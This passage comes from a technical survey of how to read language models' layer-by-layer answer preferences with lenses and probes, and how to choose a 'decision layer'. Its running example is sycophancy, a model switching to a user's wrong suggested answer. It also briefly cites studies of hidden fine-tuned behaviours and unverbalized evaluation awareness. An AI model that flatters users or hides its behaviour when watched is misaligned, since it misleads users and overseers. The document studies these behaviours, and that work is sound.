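The identity matrix $I$ represents the vector's direct path to the output, and the rest represents the vector's effect through later layers. The logit lens keeps only $I$. If the later layers respond weakly to the vector, the two lenses agree, as they do near the end of the network.

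Fitting a J-lens requires text but no labels or training. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and needed one backward pass, the computation that yields derivatives, for each entry of the vector. In their main test, a lens fitted on only ten sequences beat the other two lenses. For some open models, researchers can download a fitted lens instead of fitting one.

Averaging over later positions matters when comparing two answers. The next letter depends only on the final vector at the last position of the prompt, but the J-lens mixes the effect on the next token with effects on everything the model might write afterwards. The published procedure gives equal weight to every pair of a position with itself or a later one. A 128-token sequence has 8,256 such pairs, and only 128 of them (1.6%) pair a position with itself. According to *REVEAL* (2026), the released code sums over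 later positions where the formula averages, but this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation removes.

*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against treating the lens's output as a next-token prediction. Suppose the vector at the bracket makes the model likely to write "D" and then explain why the user's "B" was wrong. The tendency to mention B later raises its J-lens score, even though the answer is D. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version that counts only a vector's effect at its own position, and report that their qualitative results held across such variants. This version seems better suited to comparing two possible next letters.

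### When an average derivative is a good summary

A derivative describes small nudges, but the lens multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole vector. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when this is justified. They compare $J_\ell$ with the matrix that would best predict the average of the present and future final-layer vectors, in the least-squares sense, from the vector at layer $\ell$. With $y$ for that average, the best matrix is

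$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y, h_\ell)\,\text{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1}$$

If the vectors at layer $\ell$ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then by Stein's identity the average Jacobian exactly equals $W^*$, even when the later layers are nonlinear.

A one-dimensional example shows that whether the average derivative matches the slope of the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of $h$. Suppose the later layers compute $y = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the line through $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ has slope 1, so the average derivative is three times too steep.

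The lens has two sources of error. The vectors may not be Gaussian, in which case $J_\ell$ differs from $W^*$, and the later layers may be so nonlinear that no single matrix describes them well. Yan and colleagues found that both errors were largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B and shrank towards the output. They calculate the total error by adding the squares of the two. This is a rough measure, because one is an error in the predicted vector and the other an error in the matrix, but the trend holds for each error separately.

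The least-squares solution also has a constant term, which the J-lens leaves out. As with the logit lens, this can move a curve above or below zero but has little effect on the gap between paired prompts, so the sign of a single J-lens curve is less reliable than the difference between two curves.

Yan and colleagues then found that a small minority of position pairs contributes most of the average. Many of these pair a position with itself or a near neighbour, especially in later layers, and others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, much of the text. Effects on the next token must therefore contribute far more to the average than their 1.6% share of the pairs. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved the lens. The researchers also tried to separate next-token effects from the rest by masking, but failed because strengthening or weakening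 one did the same to the other.

Another possible remedy is to use more than one matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which studies how to detect hidden behaviours added by fine-tuning, describes a version that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results. This should help where the later layers process different kinds of vector differently.

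### Probes trained on correct answers

Unlike the lenses, a probe requires labels for the correct answers. Researchers collect vectors from one layer for many questions, label each with the correct answer, and fit a classifier. For two answers, a linear probe computes $v \cdot h_\ell + c$ and picks one answer if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Researchers fit both $v$ and $c$ to the labelled examples, without using the model's unembedding.

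In the helium pair, the correct answer is D in both prompts. A perfect probe for the correct answer would therefore return D in both, even though the model writes B when the user suggests it, and the probe's two curves would not diverge. If the logit lens favours B at some layer where the probe returns D, both readouts may still be right, because the correct answer may be recoverable from a vector that pushes the output towards B. A probe trained on the answers the model gives would be closer to a tuned lens.

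A probe may also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. With thousands of entries per vector and only a few hundred questions, a classifier can memorise its training examples or pick up something that happens to correlate with the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends comparing each probe with a control task in which the labels are random. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A probe with 90% accuracy has a selectivity of only five percentage points if the same kind of probe reaches 85% on random labels. The survey also recommends using the simplest probe that works, because a powerful nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model.

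Low accuracy from a linear probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form a linear classifier can't detect. Probes fitted separately at each layer also have their own scales, so a higher score at the next layer doesn't mean the preference grew.

### Four readouts, four directions

For a choice between two answers, all four readouts reduce to nearly the same calculation. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models normalise a vector $x$ by computing $\Gamma x / r(x)$, where $\Gamma$ stretches each entry by a learned factor and $r(x)$ is a positive number that measures the vector's size. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use this to write each token's J-lens score as a dot product divided by a number that all tokens share. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's gives

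$$z_a - z_b = \frac{(J_\ell^\top \Gamma d) \cdot h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on whether the dot product of $h_\ell$ and $J_\ell^\top \Gamma d$ is positive or negative. The same steps work for the logit lens and the tuned lens.

| Readout | Direction it uses | Constant | What fitting it takes | What a lead for D suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
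| Logit lens | $\Gamma d$ | none | nothing | The vector already points towards D in the output's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell^\top \Gamma d$ | $b_\ell \cdot \Gamma d$ | text and the model's own predictions | Vectors like this one usually lead to D |
| J-lens | $J_\ell^\top \Gamma d$ | none | text and many backward passes | The vector tends to push the model towards writing D, now or later |
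| Probe | learned | learned | questions with known answers | The correct answer, D, is recoverable |

The logit lens uses the same direction at every layer, so its curve can change sign only if the vector changes. With the other three methods, the direction also changes between layers, so a sudden jump may come from the fitted map. Plotting how similar the directions at neighbouring layers are would help distinguish a change in the vector from a change in the map.

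### How the lenses compare in practice

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out an unstated intermediate concept, such as "Mars" in the earlier example. They checked how high each lens ranked that concept at its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including the multi-step questions, and large on the other four, which covered translation, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last. On two sets it found almost nothing, probably because it had learned to predict the next token, which at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

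Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the concept from the vectors. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The researchers consider this desirable because they designed the J-lens to expose intermediate steps, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know whether the next letter will be D or B.

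The J-lens gave coherent results between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers its output was mostly noise, and in later layers all three lenses converged on the next token. The upper limit matters little for two-answer comparisons, because the readout should match the model's output in the last layers.

The lower limit is harder to interpret. Either the early layers contain nothing close to a verbal answer, or they do and the lens can't read it. One experiment that didn't use the J-lens suggests that the model's representations change around this limit. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to one country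 and then switched abruptly to the other. But the errors that Yan and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B are also largest in early layers, so the lens would probably read those layers poorly whatever the vectors contained.

Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the layers, the J-lens often found intermediate concepts that the logit lens missed. If the same proportions held in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this range would run from about layer 12 to layer 19. It would include the layers described earlier, where swapping vectors already began to restore the original answer although the logit lens showed no clear preference. Plotting a J-lens curve for those prompts would be a good way to test whether the logit lens missed the opinion's early effect. The proportions may not carry over, though, since the estimated range was 61% to 94% in Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model that also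 has 32 layers.

#### Minerva-7B

That estimate comes from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, in which Davide and Collovà (2026) compared the J-lens with the plain logit lens and a probe on the same wrong answers. They used 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood phrased in five ways. One phrasing took the falsehood for granted, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The model's answers to 29 of the 125 prompts were wrong and could be examined with the lenses. They counted the correct answer as present if it was among the top ten tokens at any layer in the 61% to 94% range.

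By this standard, the J-lens found the correct answer in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21. The logit lens found none that the J-lens missed, but a difference of four cases isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). The difference also depends on the cut-off. The four answers that only the J-lens found ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. With a cut-off of 25, the logit lens would have found them too, and the J-lens would have found no more.

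The J-lens found more correct answers at every depth, though the margins were small:

| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

In the first third of the layers, the J-lens found six answers that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens found four that the J-lens missed. This difference looks more like noise than an advantage. Davide and Collovà fitted their J-lens on 100 sequences, a tenth of the number Gurnee and colleagues used, which may have made its early readings noisier.

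They next removed the direction of the false answer from the vectors in 25 of these cases and had the model answer again. An automatic check found the correct answer in 13 of the new responses when they removed the J-lens direction and in 12 when they removed the logit-lens direction. Human annotators accepted 11 of the J-lens responses and none of the responses after the removal of a random direction. The logit lens did about as well as the J-lens on this model at these depths, although Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens and the tuned lens are largely unsuitable for interventions.

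Davide and Collovà trained the probe on 640 prompts about other facts to detect whether a prompt contained a false premise. Its accuracy peaked at 77% at layer 10 and was only about 61% in the layers where the lenses worked best. Some information about the false premise was therefore available well before the correct answer was easiest to read as a word. Removing the probe's direction from the vectors restored none of the 25 correct answers.

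Davide and Collovà conclude that a property can be decodable without controlling the output. Their experiment is a weak test of this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true. The probe had learned to detect false premises, not to tell Paris from London, so there is little reason to expect that removing its direction would make the right name appear. They also removed the direction at layers 19 to 29, although the probe worked best at layer 10.

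#### GPT-2

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model put first. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed within the top 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at one layer out of 23, where it ranked the token 220th and the logit lens ranked it 221st.

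Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not change the result. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's early ranks up to twentyfold, but it still performed worse at every layer. When only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries were kept, the lens returned commas, spaces and other common tokens for almost every prompt. These tokens rank well by default, which explains an apparent reversal of the outcome at seven layers.

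Most of this doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who had reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The results for tokens up to five places ahead are more damaging. The J-lens averages over later positions, so it should do better there, but it was again clearly worse, and in GPT-2 medium the deficit was larger for the more distant tokens than for the nearest one.

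Even so, the test measured prediction of a continuation's exact words, which isn't the same as finding an unstated concept such as "Mars". GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters and may do little multi-step reasoning of this kind. The failure is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in small models, but it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

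### Choosing a readout for two answers

The logit lens is the sensible starting point for tracking which of two tokens the model will write next. It needs no fitting, is exact at the last layer, and uses the same direction at every layer. In the first half of the network, however, a flat curve may mean only that the lens can't read the vectors. It helps to add the J-lens there, ideally in the version that counts only a position's effect on itself. The tuned lens is the right choice for predicting the model's eventual answer as early as possible, but a poor one for determining when the model arrived at it. A probe can check whether the correct answer is still recoverable after the model's preference has shifted to the wrong one.

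The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of lens. In the helium run, a preference for the word "helium" may appear in an earlier layer than a preference for the letter D, so it makes sense to plot both comparisons. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker in its response. With one set of words, the median prediction score across four benchmarks was 0.531, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different readout, based on an extended word list, scored 0.717 with the same lens.

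Answers longer than one token are a problem for every lens. Gong and colleagues give the example of a vector that represents "black hole", for which a token-level lens can show only "black". Their method uses such fragments to suggest whole phrases and then scores each phrase against the vector. Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, it ranked the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts with fragments from the J-lens, and for 54.5% with fragments from the R-lens, a newer alternative. This suggests that the J-lens can probably be improved on as a token-level readout too.

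Instead of scoring two chosen answers, researchers can decode the difference between the vectors from the paired prompts. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space*, using pairs in which only one prompt gave the model a reason to be uncertain, without naming the reason. When they read the difference through the J-lens, pairs built around conflicting evidence produced words such as "controversial", and pairs with missing information produced "cannot" and "unable". Decoding the difference for the helium pair could show whether the added opinion mainly contributes the letter B, or also something like agreement or doubt.

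Reporting at least two readouts is best because their errors have different causes. If the logit lens and the J-lens both show the paired curves separating at layer 17, a change of coordinates is unlikely to explain the separation. If the tuned lens shows them separating at layer 8 and the others don't, it may be relying on a correlate of the answer, or the others may be missing a real difference. Only an intervention on the vectors can determine which. Readouts can be compared by the layers where their curves separate or cross zero, but not by the heights of the curves. Agreement between readouts doesn't rule out faults they share, such as code that normalises the vectors twice or a score that unrelated decoy words would match.

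*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of yes/no questions with a tuned lens in place of the logit lens. The results on the same 100 prompts barely changed. The check used a single training run and only some of the layers, but it took little work and removed the obvious objection that the results depended on the logit lens.

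Using several readouts also makes it easier to find a desired result by chance. With four readouts, two sets of answer tokens and 32 layers, some combination will often show the curves separating at an early layer. Researchers can avoid this by naming the main readout before they look at the curves and reporting the others whether or not they show the same result.

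## How a curve becomes a decision layer

A preference trajectory has a value for every layer, but papers usually report a single layer at which the model "decides". To find that layer, researchers must choose what to plot against depth and which rule to use to pick a layer from the plot. Either choice can change the result by several layers.

### What to plot against depth

The logit difference is the simplest quantity to plot. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a tuned lens to plot the logit of the unbiased answer minus the logit of the answer that agrees with the user. Plotting only one answer's logit is riskier. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that layer 31 of Olmo 7B Instruct raises the logits of all tokens together, so the right letter's logit jumps at that layer without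 changing its probability.

Another option is the probability restricted to the answer options, which applies softmax to their logits alone:

$$p_D = \frac{e^{z_D}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

Like the logit difference, this measure leaves out all other tokens, but it compresses large leads.

The rank of an answer among the options, from 1 to 4, does not depend on the size of the margins. This makes it easier to compare models and layers whose logits have different scales, but a tiny change in the logits can swap first and second place.

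To follow preferences under user opinions, Wang and colleagues rescale the logits at each layer so that the lowest option scores 0 and the highest scores 1:

$$DS(x) = \frac{z_x - \min(z_A,z_B,z_C,z_D)}{\max(z_A,z_B,z_C,z_D) - \min(z_A,z_B,z_C,z_D) + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-9}$ and only prevents division by zero. A serious drawback of this decision score is that it hides how far the top option leads the others. The top option scores $0.01/0.01 = 1$ if the four logits are $(0.01, 0, 0, 0)$, and $10/10 = 1$ if they are $(12, 2, 2, 2)$.

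| Measure for the top option | Logits (0.01, 0, 0, 0) | Logits (12, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the next option | 0.01 | 10 |
| Probability among the four | 25.2% | 99.99% |
| Rank | 1 | 1 |
| Decision score | 1 | 1 |

The average decision score over many questions therefore mainly reflects how consistently an answer leads, rather than how large its lead is. The score can also change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose D, B, A and C have logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, so B scores 0.5. If A's logit then drops to −2, B's score rises to 0.75, although the logits of B and D have not changed.

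The last common measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two runs directly. With $P$ and $Q$ for the distributions that the readout gives for the two prompts at the same layer,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The researcher doesn't have to choose answer tokens, so this can reveal effects that a comparison of D and B would miss. But it doesn't show which answer gained, and changes in unrelated words count too.

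KL divergence also rises late. For small gaps, it grows with the square of the gap, so its curve can look flat while the preferences are already separating. With two options and logit differences of 0.1 and −0.1, the divergence is about 0.005, and doubling both differences quadruples it to 0.02. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues' decision scores turned around layer 19, while the divergence peaked around layer 23. They interpret the delay as a second stage of processing, but the measure could produce some of it.

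### Rules for picking a layer

Let $s_\ell$ be the logit difference at layer $\ell$ for the plain prompt, and let $s'_\ell$ be the same difference for the paired prompt. The gap is $g_\ell = s_\ell - s'_\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer.

The first-divergence rule looks for the earliest visible effect of the changed text:

$$\min\{\ell : |g_\ell| > \tau\}$$

It needs a threshold $\tau$ because two different prompts almost never give exactly equal values in a real model, even at layer 1.

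The fixed-sign rule works on a single curve and finds the layer from which the eventual winner stays ahead:

$$\min\{\ell : \text{sign}(s_k) = \text{sign}(s_L) \text{ for all } k \geq \ell\}$$

This idea comes from image recognition. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, called this layer the prediction depth. They classified each image at several depths of a network, using the labels of the 30 training images whose internal vectors were closest to its own at that depth. The prediction depth is the earliest point from which all these classifications match the network's final one. Predictions tended to settle early for typical images of a class and late for confusing or mislabelled ones. Predictions that settled early were also more likely to be right.

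Language-model studies use several versions of this rule. Hu and colleagues define "time to decision" as the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. Their printed formula takes the maximum over qualifying layers where it should take the minimum, so it returns the last layer for every question the model gets right. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, uses the minimum. It also classifies how each prediction changed before it settled, because one prediction that settles at layer 15 may have changed once and another many times.

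*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracks the first and last times the eventual token enters the top few ranks. If a token enters the top ten at layer 8, drops out, then returns at layer 20 and stays, its first crossing is at layer 8 and its last is at layer 20. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead uses the first layer where the whole distribution is close enough to the final one, which can be well after the top token has stopped changing.

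The steepest-change rule picks the layer with the largest step:

$$\arg\max_\ell\,(s_\ell - s_{\ell-1})$$

For a curve that ends below zero, the equivalent is the largest fall. Hu and colleagues use a steepest-change measure too, but their formula returns the layer before the step instead of the layer after it. Some code also numbers layers from 0 and some from 1, so two papers can report layer numbers that differ by two for the same step.

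Finally, the half-gap rule, which Halawi and colleagues introduced for differences in accuracy over a dataset, also works for a logit gap:

$$\min\{\ell : g_\ell / g_L \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

### An eight-layer example

Here are invented logit differences between D and B for an eight-layer model. Positive values favour D.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
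| Plain prompt | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| With the opinion | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The runs diverge at layer 4. In the plain run, D stays ahead from layer 5, and its lead grows most at layer 6, by 1.4. The gap passes 2.5, half its final value, at layer 7. The four rules give four different layers, all of them correct, because each rule measures something different.

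The result also depends on which curve the researcher uses:

| Rule | Plain prompt | With the opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divergence, threshold 0.1 | – | – | 4 |
| Sign stays fixed | 5 | 3 | – |
| Steepest change | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Half of the final value | 6 | 7 | 7 |

In the run with the opinion, B is ahead from layer 3 onwards. The plain prompt gives exactly the same value at layer 3, so B's early lead comes from something the prompts share, possibly a bias in the readout, rather than from the opinion.

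Converting the logits to probabilities changes the results again. If D and B are the only options, the gap in D's probability is 0.48 at layer 6 and 0.83 at layer 8. It therefore passes half its final value at layer 6 instead of layer 7. It also rises most at layer 6, whereas the logit gap rises most at layer 8.

The rules are vulnerable to different errors. If the readout lowers both curves by 0.5 at every layer except the last, where the logit lens is exact, D stays ahead only from layer 6, and its steepest rise moves to layer 8, where the bias disappears. First divergence and half-gap still give layers 4 and 7, because the bias cancels in the gap between the curves. This is a good reason to use a gap-based rule to measure the effect of the added text.

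First divergence depends on the threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the decision layer to layer 5, and raising it to 1 moves it to layer 6. Half-gap needs no such threshold but depends heavily on the final value. If the final plain value were 7 instead of 3, half the gap would be 4.5 and the rule would give layer 8, although no value before layer 8 had changed.

A very small difference can change the layer that the fixed-sign rule picks. If the value at layer 5 of the plain run were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the rule would pick layer 6, and the other three results would stay the same. Requiring a minimum lead reduces this sensitivity. With the lead of 2 that Zhang and colleagues require for commitment, the plain run settles at layer 7 and the run with the opinion at layer 8.

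### False starts and gradual changes

Noise is a particular problem for first-divergence rules because neighbouring layers share most of their vector. If noise pushes a value over the threshold at one layer, it will probably stay there for the next few, so requiring several consecutive layers above the threshold can do little to prevent false detections.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on artificial data in which a weak signal began at stage 20 of 65. When the noise at each stage was independent, a rule requiring three consecutive stages placed the start two stages late. When noise was strongly correlated between neighbouring stages, the same rule placed it at stage 1, nineteen stages too early. Requiring five consecutive stages gave stage 20, but resampling the data produced an interval 22 stages wide, so the correct answer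 was probably partly luck.

They then measured the false-alarm rate on a real model that predicts protein structures. They shuffled the labels their probes had to predict, using the same shuffle at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. The three-layer rule gave false alarms on 12% to 17% of the resulting curves and the five-layer rule on 4% to 7%, against a target of 5%. A similar test should work for paired prompts. The researcher would randomly choose which prompt in each pair to treat as the plain one, keep that choice at every layer, and count how often the rule still detects a divergence.

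In the same protein model, the signal was above the threshold from the first layer, so first detection couldn't distinguish between types of protein. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore also reported the first layer to reach 90% of the total gain over layer 1. In the eight-layer example, this would be layer 8 for the plain prompt.

None of these rules shows that a change was sudden. A steepest-change rule returns a layer even if every step is almost the same size. A settling layer can also fall in the middle of a gradual change, as *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) illustrates. The paper identified the layer from which the top prediction stayed the same for each generated token. In the six models tested, most tokens settled near the top of the stack. The paper also plotted the distance between each layer's distribution and the final one for two models,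 and in both the distance shrank gradually.

### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make the much stronger claim that each model abruptly settles multiple-choice answers at a fixed layer, whatever the subject, and that this is a property of the architecture.

The experiments tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 random questions from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining scientific facts, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions. Every question had four options, and the prompt ended with an opening bracket, as in the helium example.

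At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D. They then averaged the rank of the letter the model eventually put first over the 100 questions. The Hard Decision Layer is the layer where this average rank improves most steeply, so it describes a dataset rather than individual questions. The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA, where the models scored highest, and SuperGPQA, where they scored lowest.

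| Model | Dataset | Layer | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Average rank before → at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26 | 87 | 86 | 2.42 → 1.01 |
| | SuperGPQA | 25 | 24 | 40 | 41 | 2.22 → 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24 | 63 | 80 | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| | SuperGPQA | 23 | 29 | 41 | 32 | 2.11 → 1.58 |
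| Granite-3.3-2B (40 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30 | 56 | 72 | 2.45 → 1.73 |
| | SuperGPQA | 33 | 27 | 36 | 41 | 2.12 → 1.74 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 45 | 68 | 76 | 1.97 → 1.36 |
| | SuperGPQA | 20 | 27 | 33 | 37 | 2.08 → 1.50 |

On QASC and MMLU-Pro, the decision layers were 25 for Qwen, 18 for Llama, 32 for Granite and 20 for Mistral. Accuracy rose more at the decision layer than after it in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

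The printed formula has its sign reversed. It selects

$$\arg\max_\ell\,\big[\overline{\text{rank}}_\ell(1) - \overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1}(1)\big]$$

where $\overline{\text{rank}}_\ell(1)$ is the average rank at layer $\ell$ of the eventual winner. Rank 1 is the best, so an improvement makes the bracket negative, and the formula picks the layer where the winner loses the most ground. If the average ranks were 2.4, 2.5, 1.1 and 1.0, it would give layer 2 instead of layer 3. The published results match the verbal definition, so this is probably only a misprint.

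#### How hard is the decision?

The results for Qwen justify the word "hard". On CommonsenseQA, the average rank of 1.01 at layer 25 means the eventual answer already ranked first in 99 of the 100 questions. The average must reach exactly 1 at the last layer, and across the four datasets layer 25 accounted for 94% to 99% of the remaining improvement.

In the other three models, the chosen layer accounted for only 34% to 69%. Llama's steepest step on MMLU-Pro was at layer 18, but many of the answers settled later. The eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.97 at that layer, so at least 33 of the 100 answers were not yet ranked first, and that minimum assumes they were all ranked last.

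Accuracy was sometimes above chance before the decision layer, contrary to what Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest. Mistral reached 45% on CommonsenseQA and 38% on QASC, compared with 25% for guessing. It is unclear exactly what "before" and "after" mean, because the same numbers appear under two captions. One describes them as averages over all the earlier or later layers, and the other describes them as values at the two neighbouring layers.

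This matters for their proposal to save computation by removing the layers after the decision. They write that this could eliminate up to 43.75% of the layers in a model like Llama without sacrificing multiple-choice performance. But Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 63% after the decision layer and 80% after the final layer. The proposal looks plausible for Qwen but not for Llama.

#### Is the layer fixed?

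Llama's decision layer moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, and Granite's moved from 32 to 33. Llama's shift is large enough to contradict the claim that the layer is the same for every dataset. Llama's final accuracy on SuperGPQA was only 32%, so it may have had no clear preference on many questions. The average rank may then have had two steps of similar size, and which one was larger may have been due to chance. Resampling the questions and recalculating the layer each time would test this by giving an interval for the layer, but the study doesn't report such intervals.

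Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 separate questions per dataset, using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. The decision layer stayed the same in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved earlier, from 23 to 18. This again suggests that 23 was a fragile result, but it also means the layer did not always stay the same after fine-tuning.

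Even if fine-tuning never moved the decision layer, that would not show that the architecture determines it, because a short round of fine-tuning leaves most of what a model learned earlier in place. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have almost the same architecture, with 32 layers each, but their decision layers are 18 and 20, respectively. If that difference is real, training must affect the position.

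The evidence for the suggested relationship with model size is weaker still. The decision layer was at 56% of the depth in the 8-billion-parameter model, 63% in the 7-billion, 69% in the 4-billion and 80% in the 2-billion. Four values would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and the models differ in much more than size. The order does not hold on SuperGPQA, where Llama's decision layer, layer 23, is at 72% of the depth, deeper than Mistral's or Qwen's.

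The decision layer stayed the same when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Qwen and Llama three or five options instead of four, or replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals. But the numerals changed how much of the accuracy gain came at that layer. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose from 57% after layer 25 to 77% at the end, a gain of 20 points, compared with only 2 points over the same layers with letters.

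Less familiar labels can shift the decision layer. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right set at layer 29.

#### What happens at the layer?

The study made no interventions, so its results can't show that the model chooses its answer at the Hard Decision Layer. The layer could instead be where an earlier choice first becomes readable with the logit lens. That would explain why the position hardly depends on the dataset, the number of options or fine-tuning. In a preliminary test on mathematical word problems, the top token in Qwen's written answers also tended to stabilise around layer 25, though less clearly. This fits a general change in readability at least as well as it fits a special step for multiple-choice questions.

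In experiments on Olmo, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question with the right answer under different letters, then copied the last position's vector from one run into the other. Copying it before layer 24 didn't change the predicted letter, but copying it at layer 24 did. In the logit lens, the largest increases came at layers 26 and 29. A rule that picks the layer with the steepest change would therefore have placed the decision at least two layers too late.

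The choice may even happen at another position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict the winning option. The probes could do this from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed "Answer: (". At those later tokens, they could predict the winner only from later layers.

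They then shuffled the letters without changing the order of the options. The probe at the line break still identified the winning option's place in the list but no longer its letter, while probes near the answer reliably identified only the letter. A sudden change in the ranking of A to D at the last position may therefore show when the model converts its choice into a letter, rather than when it makes the choice.

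### Right and wrong answers

If a decision layer marked the point where a model had worked out the answer, we might expect it to appear later or less sharply when the model was unsure. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with five models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters and 11 multiple-choice datasets, using wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertainty. At each layer they applied a tuned lens and calculated probabilities over the answer labels alone.

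For each model, the curve of the eventual answer was averaged separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Both curves rose abruptly at about the same layers, but the curve for wrong answers then levelled off at a lower probability. A sharp, stable preference in the middle of the network therefore does not indicate that the answer is correct.

If ten questions each flipped suddenly at a different layer, their average would still rise gradually. Two groups could also have similar averages even if their individual questions behaved differently. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculated the prediction depth of every question. The distributions for right and wrong answers peaked at similar layers.

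However, wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, as in Baldock and colleagues' image classifiers. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of the correlations between being wrong and settling late were positive and that 80% were below 0.3. But their table lists 85 correlations, of which 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3. The relationship is weak with either set of figures, since even the largest correlation, 0.484, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

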